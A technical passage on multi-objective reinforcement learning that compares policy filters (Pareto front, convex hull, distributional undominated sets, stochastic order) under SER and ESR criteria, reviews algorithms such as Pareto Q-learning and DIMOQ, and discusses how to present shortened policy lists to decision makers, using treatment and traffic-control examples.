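convex hull ⊆ CDUS ⊆ DUS

Neither the Pareto front nor the CDUS always contains the other. For example, the value vectors of P, Q and R are (1, 5), (5, 1) and (2, 2). If the user must choose one of these policies, all three are on the front, but R is not in the CDUS. An SER user whose utility is the smaller of the two averages gets 2 from R and only 1 from P or Q, so pruning to the CDUS would remove this user's best option. If the user may toss a fair coin to choose between P and Q, the averages are (3, 3), and R is no longer on the front.

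Conversely, an ESR user may prefer a policy that is Pareto-dominated. Suppose policy S always returns (2, 5), and policy T returns (1, 5) or (3, 3) with equal probability. T's value vector is (2, 4), so S Pareto-dominates it, and no SER user with a strictly increasing utility function would choose T. But S does not distributionally dominate T, because T exceeds 2 on the first objective half the time and S never does. An ESR user with the utility function v₁² + 0.1v₂ gets 4.5 from S and 5.4 from T. The guarantee applies to this function because its cross-derivative is zero, but a non-positive cross-derivative still allows risk-seeking within a single objective.

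A planner who does not know whether the user's criterion is SER or ESR therefore can't rely on either set alone. The DUS contains both sets, although under ESR its guarantee is subject to the same restriction on the cross-derivative.

If the environment and all policies are deterministic, the front, the DUS and the CDUS are the same. In this case, a mixture can distributionally dominate a policy that always returns v only if every return in the mixture is at least as high as v on every objective, so at least one policy in the mixture Pareto-dominates that policy by itself. The hull can still be smaller. For example, it excludes the middle mining site, at (4, 4), which is in the other three sets.

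#### Changing the scale

The hull also depends on how one measures each objective. If the mining company's owner takes the square root of every yield, the sites' vectors (1, 9), (4, 4) and (9, 1) become (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). The middle site then lies on the line between the other two, so it becomes part of the hull.

Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *The comparative statics of dominance*, prove that applying a strictly increasing concave function, such as the square root, to each objective's value never removes an option from the set of options that no mixture dominates, and that applying a strictly increasing convex function never adds one.

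When returns are random, rescaling them before averaging can change the Pareto front too. If we square the first objective, S averages (4, 5) and T averages (5, 4), so T joins the front. The DUS and the CDUS stay the same under any strictly increasing change of scale, because they depend only on the probabilities of passing thresholds. This is an advantage if the planner has no good reason to prefer one scale, but the sets are larger.

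#### How large the sets are

Röpke and colleagues compared the sizes of the four sets on randomly generated problems with two objectives. The table shows averages over five problems of each size:

| States | Actions | Policies in the DUS | Share in the CDUS | Share on the Pareto front | Share in the convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 13 | 96% | 40% | 36% |
| 10 | 3 | 372 | 61% | 6% | 3% |
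| 15 | 4 | 639 | 53% | 3% | 1% |

In the largest problems, the CDUS had roughly 340 policies and the Pareto front about 20. The learning algorithm merged similar distributions whenever a set exceeded a fixed limit, so the true sets may be larger.

The CDUS contained the whole front in every experiment, even though more than half of the front's policies in the larger problems were outside the hull. Cases like R therefore seem to be uncommon in random problems, while cases like T are very common. Several hundred policies are too many for an ESR user to inspect one by one. But each policy in the CDUS is best for some utility function in the class, so without more information about the user's preferences, a planner can't safely remove any policies except those that are optimal only in ties.

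## Discarding partial policies during planning

There are usually far too many complete policies for a planner to list them all and then filter the list. Most algorithms instead work backwards from the end of the run, comparing the possible continuations at each state and dropping those that look worse. Dropping a continuation permanently removes every complete policy that would have used it.

### A set of vectors for each state

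With one objective, dynamic programming stores one number for each state and action, which is the expected return of taking the action and then continuing as well as possible. With several objectives there may be no single best continuation, so White proposed in 1982 to store a set of vectors. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, describe this method. It computes the set Q(s, a) for a state s and an action a in three steps:

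1. For each possible next state s′, pool the sets of all its actions and remove every vector that another vector in the pool Pareto-dominates. Call the remaining set ND(s′).
2. Pick one vector from each ND(s′) and average the picks, weighted by the transition probabilities.
3. Multiply the average by γ and add the expected immediate reward.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 for every combination of picks gives

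Q(s, a) = { r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) : v(s′) ∈ ND(s′) for every s′ }

Suppose a run lasts two steps, without discounting, and each step offers a choice of rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With one step left, none of these dominates another, so the planner keeps all three. With two steps left, the possible totals are (6, 0), (4, 1), (3, 3), (2, 2), (1, 4) and (0, 6). The planner drops only (2, 2), because (3, 3) dominates it.

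The planner needs the sets even if it knows the utility function. Suppose the user's utility is the smaller of the two average totals. A planner that kept only the reward with the highest utility at each step would choose (1, 1) twice, for a utility of 2, when taking (3, 0) and then (0, 3) would give a utility of 3.

#### Why pruning is safe for averages

Under scalarised expected returns (SER), dropping dominated vectors at every state loses nothing if the utility function is strictly increasing. Suppose a complete policy reaches state s′ at time t after a particular history, which has probability p. From there it continues with the value vector v, although another continuation has a vector v′ that dominates v. If we change only what the policy does after this history, its value vector from the start changes by

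p γᵗ (v′ − v)

This difference is not negative on any objective, and it is positive on at least one if p and γ are positive. The new policy then dominates the old one, so the old one was not optimal. The accrued reward does not affect this comparison because it adds the same amount to the value of both policies.

If users accept mixture policies or have linear utility functions, the planner can discard more partial policies, keeping only those on the convex hull in each state. Van Moffaert and Nowé describe a 2008 algorithm by Barrett and Narayanan that does this.

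Without such a restriction, the sets can become very large. Suppose each of 20 steps offers a choice between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a discount factor of 0.9. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible schedules. Each has a different value vector, and all the vectors lie on one downward-sloping line, so none dominates another. Rounding the values to three decimals leaves fewer than 9,000 different vectors, and the rounding error is small and easy to bound.

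#### Stationary policies

The safety argument relies on changing what a policy does after one history without changing anything else. A stationary policy can't be changed this way because it has to do the same thing on every visit to a state.

In the two-step example, the stationary policies have totals (6, 0), (0, 6) and (2, 2), and none of these dominates another. But the planner has already dropped (2, 2) in favour of (3, 3), which requires switching actions. If it deletes the non-stationary policies at the end, only (6, 0) and (0, 6) remain. A user whose utility is the smaller of the two totals then gets 0 instead of 2.

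The planner can't guarantee a stationary policy by checking each state separately, because stationarity is a condition on all visits together. Van Moffaert and Nowé mention a 2007 algorithm by Wiering and de Jong that enforces consistent choices during planning, but it works only if transitions are deterministic. Van Moffaert and Nowé's own method accepts non-stationary policies.

### Pareto Q-learning

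Set-valued dynamic programming needs a model of the environment. Pareto Q-learning, which Van Moffaert and Nowé introduced, learns the sets from experience instead.

Ordinary Q-learning moves a stored estimate towards the observed reward plus the best estimate in the next state. With sets of vectors, it isn't clear which stored vector to move towards which vector in the next state. Vectors also appear and disappear as the estimates change, so any matching soon becomes invalid.

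Pareto Q-learning avoids the matching by storing the average immediate reward for each state and action separately from the current set of undominated vectors in the next state. It adds the two only when it needs the result. If transitions are random, it stores both for each possible next state and counts how often each one occurs.

To decide which action to try during learning, the algorithm has to score whole sets. Van Moffaert and Nowé tested three scores:

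- the hypervolume of the action's set
- the number of its vectors that no vector of another action dominates
- whether it has at least one such vector

The third score gave the best final results. The first two kept favouring certain actions even after the estimates had settled, so the algorithm neglected other parts of the problem.

A user who has picked a vector at the start still needs to know which actions produce it. The algorithm tracks the chosen vector because choosing any undominated action at each step can give a dominated total. In the two-step example, taking (1, 1) twice gives (2, 2), which is dominated. Suppose instead that the first action earns (0.2, 0) and leads to a choice between (0.9, 0.5), (2.0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6). A user who wants (2.2, 0.4) subtracts the first reward, which leaves (2.0, 0.4), and takes the second option.

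With random transitions, an exact match may not exist, so the algorithm picks the closest vector. A planner could avoid this guesswork by recording which next-state vectors were used to compute each vector.

In Van Moffaert and Nowé's tests on the submarine problem, Pareto Q-learning eventually found all ten Pareto-optimal policies. They argue that it converges because White's procedure does, but give no formal proof.

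### How accrued reward changes the comparison

Under expected scalarised returns (ESR), pruning by value vectors can remove the best continuation. Suppose a patient whose utility is the product of efficacy and comfort has already been through part of a treatment, with an accrued reward of (k, k). The patient can continue in one of two ways:

- a sure (0.45, 0.45)
- an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1)

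The sure continuation gives a utility of (k + 0.45)² = k² + 0.9k + 0.2025. The gamble gives k(k + 1) = k² + k, whichever way it turns out. The sure continuation is therefore better when 0.1k < 0.2025, or k < 2.025.

| Accrued reward | Utility with the sure continuation | Utility with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2025 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2.1025 | 2 |
| (2.025, 2.025) | 6.1256 | 6.1256 |
| (3, 3) | 11.9025 | 12 |

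The gamble averages 0.05 more on each objective, and this advantage is worth more to a patient who has already accrued a lot of reward. The penalty for its negative covariance is 0.25 regardless of accrued reward.

A planner that prunes by averages removes the sure continuation at every k, because (0.5, 0.5) dominates (0.45, 0.45). A planner that compares only the expected utilities of the continuations makes the opposite mistake. It removes the gamble, because the gamble's expected utility is 0 and the sure continuation's is 0.2025, even though the gamble is the better choice for any k above 2.025.

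A single policy may need to use both continuations from the same state. If a run is equally likely to arrive with (1, 1) or (3, 3), always taking the sure continuation gives an expected utility of 7.0025, and always taking the gamble gives 7. Taking the sure continuation after (1, 1) and the gamble after (3, 3) gives about 7.05.

If rewards are discounted, the switching point also depends on time. After t steps, discounting multiplies the values of both continuations by γᵗ relative to the accrued reward, so the switching point falls to 2.025γᵗ.

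### Comparisons that hold for every past

To discard a continuation without knowing the accrued reward, a planner needs a comparison that stays valid whatever happened before. The usual stochastic order meets this requirement. If continuation X is at least as good as continuation Y in this order, we can pair their runs so that X's return is never lower than Y's on any objective. The pairing extends to complete runs in two steps:

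1. **Accrued reward:** if x is at least as high as y on every objective, then a + γᵗx is at least as high as a + γᵗy for any accrued reward a.
2. **Random transitions:** two policies that differ only in this continuation can share the same random history until they reach the state. From there we use the pairing of X and Y. In runs that never reach the state, the two policies have the same return.

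The complete return with X is therefore never lower than with Y, and every user with an increasing utility function is at least as well off with X, so the planner can discard Y. In the patient's case, the planner keeps both continuations, because neither outcome of the gamble is at least 0.45 on both objectives and the sure outcome is below 1 on both.

Pareto dominance between averages also remains valid after adding accrued reward and averaging over next states, but that helps only under SER.

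Distributional dominance also remains valid under both operations, so pruning with it is safe for the users its guarantee covers, but it can discard the best continuation for other users. In the earlier counterexample, X gives (2.1, 4.1) or (4.1, 2.1) and distributionally dominates Y, which gives (2, 2), (2, 4) or (4, 4). A user with the product utility who has already accrued (k, k) prefers Y if k is below about 3.6.

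If the criterion is known to be ESR, a planner can also prune at each state by comparing partial policies with mixtures of others, because the expected utility of a complete policy is linear in the distribution of the continuation.

### Adding the accrued reward to the state

If the utility function is known during planning, the planner can avoid sets by making the accrued reward part of the state. Kim and colleagues define an augmented state consisting of the original state, the accrued reward and the time. The policy can then select different actions for two runs that reach the same original state with different accrued rewards.

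The planner also needs a single reward for each step. Applying the utility function to each step's reward vector would be wrong, because utility depends on the total. Kim and colleagues instead use the change in utility that the step causes:

r̃ₜ = u(accrued reward + new reward) − u(accrued reward)

On the first step they use only the first term. A run of three steps with the product utility shows how this works:

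| New reward | Accrued reward afterwards | Utility of accrued reward | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | (3, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| (0, 3) | (3, 4) | 12 | 9 |

The transformed rewards add up to 12, the utility of the whole run, because each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once. Applying the product to each reward separately would give 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.

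Maximising the expected sum of the transformed rewards is the same as maximising ESR, so any single-objective method can solve the augmented problem. At k = 1, for example, the patient's sure continuation has a transformed reward of 1.1025 and the gamble has 1. At k = 3, the rewards are 2.9025 and 3, respectively.

Kim and colleagues developed the method for learning from a fixed dataset. They point out that some earlier work gave the whole utility as a single reward at the end of the run, leaving a learning algorithm with less information about individual steps. For their two-level objective, the transformed reward is a vector with one entry per inner function. If the outer function is strictly increasing, pruning by the averages of these vectors is safe within each augmented state.

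Adding accrued rewards to the state makes the state space much larger. If each of two objectives earns a whole number from 0 to 10 at every step, there can be 201² = 40,401 different accrued rewards after 20 steps for each original state. If rewards can be any real numbers, the augmented space is generally continuous, and a planner has to approximate it.

#### One policy for each utility function

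When the utility function is unknown, a planner can solve the augmented problem for many utility functions. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-stage algorithm, DPMORL, that does this.

The first stage generates varied utility functions. Each is a small neural network whose weights can't be negative, so its output never falls when an objective improves. Training pushes each function away from its nearest neighbour, in both its values and its slopes. The algorithm then adds 0.01 times the average of the objectives to each function, which makes it strictly increasing.

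The second stage trains one policy for each function. Like Kim and colleagues' later method, it adds the accrued reward to the state and rewards changes in utility. With discounting, it also multiplies each transformed reward by γ⁻ᵗ to cancel the learning algorithm's discount.

Cai and colleagues prove that any policy optimal for a strictly increasing utility function is undominated in the usual stochastic order. DPMORL therefore never needs to compare continuations, so it can't discard a good one by applying the wrong dominance test. But it optimizes only for the utility functions in its collection, so it may fail to produce a good policy for a user whose utility function isn't among them.

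Variety among functions also doesn't guarantee variety among policies. Doubling a function leaves its ranking of policies unchanged, so distances between functions mean little until the functions share a common scale. Even then, two quite different functions may have the same best policy.

#### Approximation guarantees

Peng, Tian and Fain, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, consider a single known utility function. They extend the usual optimality equation of dynamic programming to include time and accrued reward. For smooth utility functions and a fixed number of objectives, they use this equation to derive an algorithm that computes an approximately optimal non-stationary policy in pseudopolynomial time, meaning time polynomial in the size of the numbers involved rather than in their number of digits.

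A planner that rounds the accrued reward to a grid shows why such conditions matter. Suppose a run has 20 steps that each earn between 0 and 1 per objective, and the total rounding error must stay below 0.1. The planner can round down to multiples of 0.005 at each step, which gives about 4,000 grid values per objective. With two objectives there are about 16 million accrued rewards to consider per state, and with three about 64 billion. The utility function has to be smooth because otherwise an error of 0.1 in the return could cause a large error in utility.

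*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Peng and Fain, 2022) had earlier shown that the general problem is hard. Finding even an approximately optimal policy for the expected geometric mean of the objectives is computationally intractable, although the states and actions fit in a table. The two results are compatible because the geometric mean isn't smooth near zero, where a tiny gain on a neglected objective can raise utility steeply.

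Another option is to learn whole return distributions when the utility function is known. *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) combines this with neural networks to learn the best ESR policy for that function, which may be nonlinear.

### Learning sets of return distributions

Distributional Multi-Objective Q-learning (DIMOQ), by Röpke and colleagues, is designed for users whose utility function is unknown. It works like Pareto Q-learning but stores return distributions instead of value vectors. It aims to find the distributional undominated set (DUS), the policies that no single policy distributionally dominates.

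1. **Estimate the transitions.** The algorithm acts at random for a while and counts how often each action leads to each next state. It then fixes these probabilities, because small later changes would keep creating slightly different distributions.
2. **Explore.** It usually takes the action whose set has the highest average score under a weighted sum of the objectives, and sometimes a random one.
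3. **Record rewards.** It adds the observed reward to an empirical distribution for that state, action and next state.
4. **Prune.** It pools the return distributions of all actions in the next state and removes those that another one distributionally dominates.
5. **Combine.** For each next state, it adds the immediate reward to each discounted distribution that remains. It then picks one distribution per next state, mixes them according to the transition probabilities, and repeats this for every combination.
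6. **Limit the sets.** It rounds the distributions to three decimals. If a set exceeds a fixed cap, it groups similar distributions into as many clusters as the cap allows. According to Röpke (2026), in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, it then keeps one random member of each cluster.

When training ends, the algorithm pools the sets of the starting state and prunes them once more.

In step 5, the continuation can depend on which next state occurs but not on the size of a random reward. Suppose one transition randomly earns either (1, 1) or (3, 3), and the patient's choice follows. DIMOQ can represent always taking the sure continuation, with an expected utility of 7.0025, and always taking the gamble, with 7, but not the policy that bases the choice on the reward received, which has an expected utility of 7.05. Including the accrued reward in the state would fix this but increase the number of states.

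#### Which test to use while learning

Distributional dominance relies on the joint cumulative test, which Röpke acknowledges is weaker than the standard order based on upper sets. He keeps the test because it is easier to compute, gives smaller sets and appears sufficient for the risk-averse users he considers.

He also recommends learning a large set first and pruning it later for specific users. This principle seems to favour the stricter order during learning, because step 4 can discard the best continuation for a user with the product utility, and no later step can restore it. A planner can check the stricter order by solving a transport problem instead of going through every upper set, which weakens the computational objection. The larger sets it produces are a more serious difficulty, because the size of the smaller ones is already a problem for DIMOQ.

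#### The experiment

Röpke and colleagues used DIMOQ to compute the sets they compared on random problems, with five problems of each size. The problems had no discounting, and each action had at most two possible next states. Each test estimated the transitions from 50,000 random walks, then ran 2,000 training episodes on a single processor core.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 5 | 10 | 15 |
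| Actions | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Maximum steps per run | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Cap on each set | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Mean size of the DUS | 13 | 372 | 639 |
| Standard deviation of the size | 11 | 212 | 222 |
| Mean share on the Pareto front | 39.9% | 6.3% | 3.4% |
| Mean running time | 81 seconds | 1 h 49 min | 17 h 1 min |
| Longest running time | 2 min 1 s | 2 h 31 min | 27 h 56 min |

The combining step accounts for much of the running time. In the large problems, each next state contributes up to 4 × 20 = 80 distributions, so two next states give up to 6,400 combinations for a single action. Clustering 6,400 combinations requires about 20 million pairwise distances. Running times also varied widely between problems of the same size. Röpke and colleagues attribute this to how transitions and rewards interact, which leads to many more undominated returns in some problems than in others.

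#### What the caps do to the figures

The reported sets are larger than the described caps would allow. If a cap of 20 applied to each of four actions in the starting state, the final set could have at most 80 policies, but the average is 639. In the medium problems the limit would be 45, but the average is 372. The program probably applied the caps only in later states and combined the results in the starting state without a limit.

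Even so, the caps make these figures hard to interpret as estimates of the true DUS. Removing continuations shrinks the final set, but it can also remove a policy that would have dominated others, which then stay in. The share on the Pareto front has a similar problem, because a policy chosen at random from a cluster is often not the one on the true front, and a worse policy can take the place of the one removed. The 3.4% therefore form the Pareto front of the policies the algorithm kept, and may not be on the true front.

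The similarity measure makes the losses less predictable. Röpke and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to each outcome but ignores how far apart the outcomes are. A policy that always returns (0.45, 0.45) is as distant from one that always returns (0.46, 0.45) as from one that always returns (5, 5). The clustering can therefore merge very different policies while keeping near-duplicates, so the error has no useful bound, unlike the error from rounding. Röpke and colleagues mention optimal transport as an alternative, which accounts for the distance between outcomes.

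#### What the random problems can show

The number of states, the number of actions, the length of a run and the cap all increase from one size to the next, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The length of a run may matter most. If every action leads to two next states, a run of three steps has up to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 decision points, and two actions give up to 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies. A run of seven steps has up to 127 decision points, and four actions give up to about 3 × 10⁷⁶ policies.

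Five problems per size is also a small sample. In the medium problems, the share on the Pareto front has a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points, larger than its mean. Random rewards may produce more or fewer undominated distributions than the rewards in problems such as managing a reservoir or planning a course of treatment.

The small problems have at most 128 policies, so the effect of the caps could be measured directly. A program could compute every return distribution, find the exact DUS and compare it with the set that DIMOQ learned.

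## What to exclude before the decision maker chooses

Which policies can be safely excluded depends on what the planner knows about how the decision maker values outcomes, because a filter that is safe for one person can remove another person's best option. It also depends on whether the utility function is applied to average returns, as in scalarised expected returns (SER), or to the returns from each run, as in expected scalarised returns (ESR).

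| Filter | Safe for | Cost of a wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Best for some weighted sum | Linear utility under SER or ESR; any strictly increasing utility under SER if the user accepts mixtures of the remaining policies | Loses compromises between the extremes |
| Pareto front | Any strictly increasing utility under SER | Under ESR, loses policies that are more reliable or do well on both objectives at once |
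| CDUS | ESR with two objectives and a strictly increasing utility whose cross-derivative is never positive | Can lose compromises under SER, and the best policy of ESR users who need both objectives to be high together |
| DUS | The same ESR users, and any strictly increasing utility under SER | Can lose the best policy of ESR users who need both objectives to be high together |
| Usual stochastic order | Any strictly increasing utility under SER or ESR | None for these users, but the list is the longest |

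All five filters also assume that the model includes every objective that matters and that the decision maker would accept the dominating policies.

### Six plans and five filters

Suppose a doctor has six treatment plans and scores each possible outcome from 0 to 10 for symptom relief and from 0 to 10 for comfort. Where the table lists two outcomes for a plan, they are equally likely. The patient has to pick one plan and may not toss a coin between plans.

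| Plan | Outcomes | Average | Weighted sum | Pareto front | CDUS | DUS | Usual stochastic order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 2) | (8, 2) | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 2 | (2, 8) | (2, 8) | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 3 | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | – | – | kept | kept | kept |
| 4 | (7, 2) or (2, 7) | (4.5, 4.5) | – | kept | – | kept | kept |
| 5 | (6, 6) or (1, 1) | (3.5, 3.5) | – | – | – | – | kept |
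| 6 | (4, 2) or (2, 4) | (3, 3) | – | – | – | – | – |

Each filter leaves a different list of plans. Plan 4 has higher averages than plan 3, so plan 3 is not on the Pareto front. An even mixture of plans 1 and 2 distributionally dominates plan 4, so plan 4 is not in the convex distributional undominated set (CDUS). Plan 4 distributionally dominates plan 5, but only plan 5 can score 6 on both objectives, so plan 5 is not excluded under the usual stochastic order. Plan 3 is at least as good as plan 6 in every run.

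The next table gives the highest utility that three different people can get from each list.

| Decision maker's utility | Weighted sum | Pareto front | CDUS | DUS | Usual stochastic order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SER: the smaller of the two averages | 2 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| ESR: the number of scores that reach 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ESR: the product of the scores | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 18.5 |

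The best plans for these three people are 4, 3 and 5, respectively. If the first person could toss a coin between plans 1 and 2, both averages would be 5, and the shortest list would be enough.

### How short should the list be?

The main argument for strict filtering is that people can't compare hundreds of options, and according to *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, a problem with five objectives can easily produce that many. The survey also describes the limits of the usual charts. A parallel coordinates plot, which draws each solution as a line across one axis per objective, becomes cluttered when there are many solutions. A scatter plot shows two objectives at a time, so plotting every pair takes 6 plots for four objectives and 55 for eleven. The survey also cites an experiment by Dy and colleagues that found a limit to how many dimensions a person can consider at once.

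Computation time is another reason, since learning the DUS took many hours even for small random problems. A dominated option can also look like a mistake. A doctor who offers plan 5 has to explain why anyone would want a treatment with lower averages than plan 4 on both objectives. A patient who cares only about averages might also choose plan 5 by accident.

Strict filtering may exclude the best plan, as it does for two of the three people above. The problem is greater when several people choose. In *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games*, Mannion and Rădulescu study a game in which two players receive the same vector of rewards but value it differently. For some pairs of nonlinear utility functions, every stable outcome they found was Pareto-dominated. Filtering by Pareto dominance would then leave only outcomes that one of the players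 wants to abandon. They searched a grid of strategies for one small game, so their result shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

Dominance filters also remove fewer policies as the number of objectives grows. If scores on different objectives were unrelated, one policy would beat another on every objective in a quarter of comparisons with two objectives, but in only about 1 in 2,000 with eleven. A planner with many objectives therefore needs some other way to help people choose, even after strict filtering.

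Much of the conflict disappears if the planner follows Röpke's advice to compute a large set first and shorten it later for each user. The larger set still requires just as much computation, but limited human attention is no longer a reason to exclude policies from it.

### Asking a few questions first

The most useful question is whether the decision maker cares about averages or about each run. This is not quite the same as asking whether the decision is repeated. The preferred balance between objectives can also change from one occasion to the next. For example, Hayes and colleagues describe a traveller who might want a different balance on the day of an important meeting.

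In the treatment example, someone who cares about averages needs to see only plans 1, 2 and 4. Someone who cares about each run needs to see only plans 1, 2, 3 and 5. Plan 4 can be excluded for this second group because everyone in it prefers plan 1 or plan 2 to plan 4.

A question about gambles can shorten the second list further. The doctor could ask the patient to choose between an even chance of (6, 6) or (1, 1), which is plan 5, and an even chance of (6, 1) or (1, 6). If the patient prefers the second gamble, plan 5 cannot be the best option:

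1. The patient likes the gamble between (6, 1) and (1, 6) better than plan 5.
2. Plan 4 is better than that gamble, because (7, 2) is better than (6, 1) and (2, 7) is better than (1, 6).
3. Plan 1 or plan 2 is better than plan 4.

The doctor needs only one answer about the right outcomes, not the sign of the cross-derivative everywhere. If the patient prefers plan 5 to the gamble, plan 5 stays on the list. A question about minimum requirements can exclude more plans. If any score below 4 is unacceptable, only plan 3 remains.

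Such answers may change. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* cites research suggesting that preferences depend on context and that people often work them out only when they have to choose. This is another reason to store the plans that the answers rule out.

### Learning preferences during the search

A program can also learn what a user wants while showing them options. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) models the user's utility with a Gaussian process, which estimates the utility of every value vector and how uncertain each estimate is. After each answer, the program updates the model and picks the next option based on both its estimated utility and the uncertainty.

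One study compared several ways of asking users which options they prefer. In pairwise comparison, the user compares the current favourite with one new option. In ranking, the user inserts the new option into a ranking of all options seen so far. In clustering, the user picks a favourite and sorts the rest into groups. In simulations with five objectives, ranking and clustering found better options than pairwise comparison, especially when the simulated user's answers were noisy.

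The advantage did not appear in a study by Zintgraf and colleagues, which collected 50 responses from online workers. Participants had one minute per method to find a good job offer. In that time they answered about 15 pairwise questions, or 8 to 10 questions of the other kinds, and they reached similar utility with each method. Ranking was the most popular method. Participants followed a written description of someone else's preferences, so the researchers could measure utility but did not test how well people can express their own preferences.

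Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam also tried the program. A simulator had run each of 256 traffic control settings for a busy area ten times and measured 11 kinds of delay and queue length. Removing the settings whose average results were Pareto-dominated left 75. That is a large reduction for 11 objectives, so the objectives probably tended to rise and fall together.

With ranking, the two experts were satisfied after 8 and 12 queries, and both ended up with the same setting. With pairwise comparison, they needed 22 and 20 queries and ended up with different settings. Two people are too few to show that ranking is better, but the result suggests that how experts are asked can influence which setting they choose.

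Removing 181 settings beforehand probably saved the experts little effort, because they looked at only a small part of the list. The program already treats more of each objective as better, so it would avoid most dominated settings anyway. But if the experts cared about single days, the removal could have excluded settings they would have preferred, since a queue that occasionally blocks a neighbouring junction may matter more than its average length suggests.

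More recent methods learn the objectives' rewards from comparisons between runs. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each comparison comes with a set of weights, because the preferred run can change with the importance of each objective. The method uses the comparisons to train a reward model with one output per objective, then trains a policy that takes the weights as input. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) also extends preference learning to several objectives. People have more to judge when they compare runs instead of averages, but weights alone can't express a requirement such as scoring at least 4 on both objectives.

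### Grouping similar policies

Another way to shorten a list is to group similar policies and show one from each group. The result depends on what counts as similar. Grouping by averages could merge Plans 3 and 4 because their averages are close. But one always gives (4, 4) and the other never comes close to it, so grouping by outcome distributions would separate them.

Policies can also differ in what they do. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* describes Ulrich's method for finding groups of solutions that are similar in both results and design. Groups that are good by one standard may be poor by the other, so Ulrich treats the grouping as a problem with two objectives.

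Mone and colleagues developed a way to check whether neighbours on the Pareto front behave alike. They recorded 50 runs of each policy and trained a neural network to turn each run's states and actions into three numbers. Averaging these numbers over the runs gives each policy a position in a "behaviour space". They then compared each policy's two nearest neighbours in this space with its two nearest neighbours on the front, using two scores:

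- **Trustworthiness** falls when policies that behave alike are far apart on the front.
- **Continuity** falls when neighbours on the front behave differently.

Both scores are 1 when the neighbours match perfectly, and about 0.5 when the two arrangements are unrelated.

| Problem | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine, treasures on both sides | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Submarine, treasures along a smooth curve | 0.99 | 1.00 |
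| Running robot, 80 policies | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Hopping robot, 160 policies | 0.945 | 0.951 |

There can be important exceptions even when scores are high. For the hopping robot, Mone and colleagues also plotted the distance between neighbouring policies in both spaces and found a pair that were close on the front but moved very differently. One lunged forward with large movements, while the other stayed more upright and moved smoothly. The pair they picked out for the running robot differed only subtly on video.

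A planner can use this check to see which policies not to merge, but it starts from the Pareto front, so it can't recover policies that Pareto dominance has removed. If a submarine goes left in half of its runs and right in the other half, averaging over runs could place its policy in the middle of the behaviour space, near one that goes straight down. Comparing the whole set of 50 positions for each policy would avoid this.

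### Showing what can happen

People who care about single runs need to see which scores occur together. Neither averages nor a separate chart for each objective would distinguish plan 4 from a plan that gave (7, 7) or (2, 2). If there are only a few possible outcomes, a doctor can list each pair of scores with its probability.

When there are many outcomes, a chart can outline the region where most of them fall. *Visualizing Clinical Significance with Prediction and Tolerance Regions* (Jahja and Lizotte, 2017) applies two kinds of region to policies in MOMDPs. A prediction region should contain the next patient's outcome with a chosen probability. A tolerance region should contain at least a chosen share of all future outcomes with a chosen level of confidence. Both show a patient the range of outcomes better than an average does, although an outline can hide separate clusters like plan 5's.

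Explaining where the uncertainty comes from also helps. Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, interviewed clinicians in cardiac critical care and found that their trust may depend more on seeing the sources of uncertainty than on its size. For a treatment plan, a chart could separate variation between patients from doubt about the model, because more data reduces only the doubt about the model.

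It is still unclear how much any of this improves decisions. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* found few systematic studies of who the decision makers are and what help they need, and concluded that much of the work relies on researchers' assumptions.

### A clinical example

*Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* (Lizotte and Laber, 2016) compares filters using data from an 18-month antipsychotic drug trial with 1,460 patients. Most patients started on one of five drugs chosen at random and could later switch to another. The two objectives were low symptom severity and low body mass index at the end of the trial, both measured in percentiles.

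Lizotte and Laber wanted to allow for patients changing their minds, since experiencing a drug's side effects can change how much a patient cares about those effects. They also thought that Pareto dominance excludes drugs too readily when the differences are small. A drug with values (4.6, 4.6) may be worth keeping alongside one with (4.9, 4.9), because the first might be cheaper or the patient might be allergic to the second.

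Their first margin rule uses a threshold Δ for differences too small to matter. Drug X removes drug Y if Y is not better by more than Δ on any objective and is worse by more than Δ on at least one. This seems sensible, but it can give inconsistent results. Suppose Δ is 0.5 and three drugs have the values (4.9, 4.9), (3, 5.2) and (1.8, 5.6):

- The first removes the second, which is 1.9 worse on one objective and only 0.3 better on the other.
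- The second removes the third, which is 1.2 worse and only 0.4 better.
- The first does not remove the third, which is 0.7 better on the second objective.

The original rule therefore keeps the third drug when the list contains only the first, but removes it when the second is added. To prevent this, Lizotte and Laber's revised rule removes Y only if Y is no better than X on any objective and worse by more than Δ on at least one. Drugs that only the original rule would remove stay on the list with a warning.

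They applied several filters to the choice of the first drug, with Δ set to 2.5 percentile points:

| Filter | Average number of drugs kept, out of five | Patients for whom it removed at least one drug |
|---|---|---|
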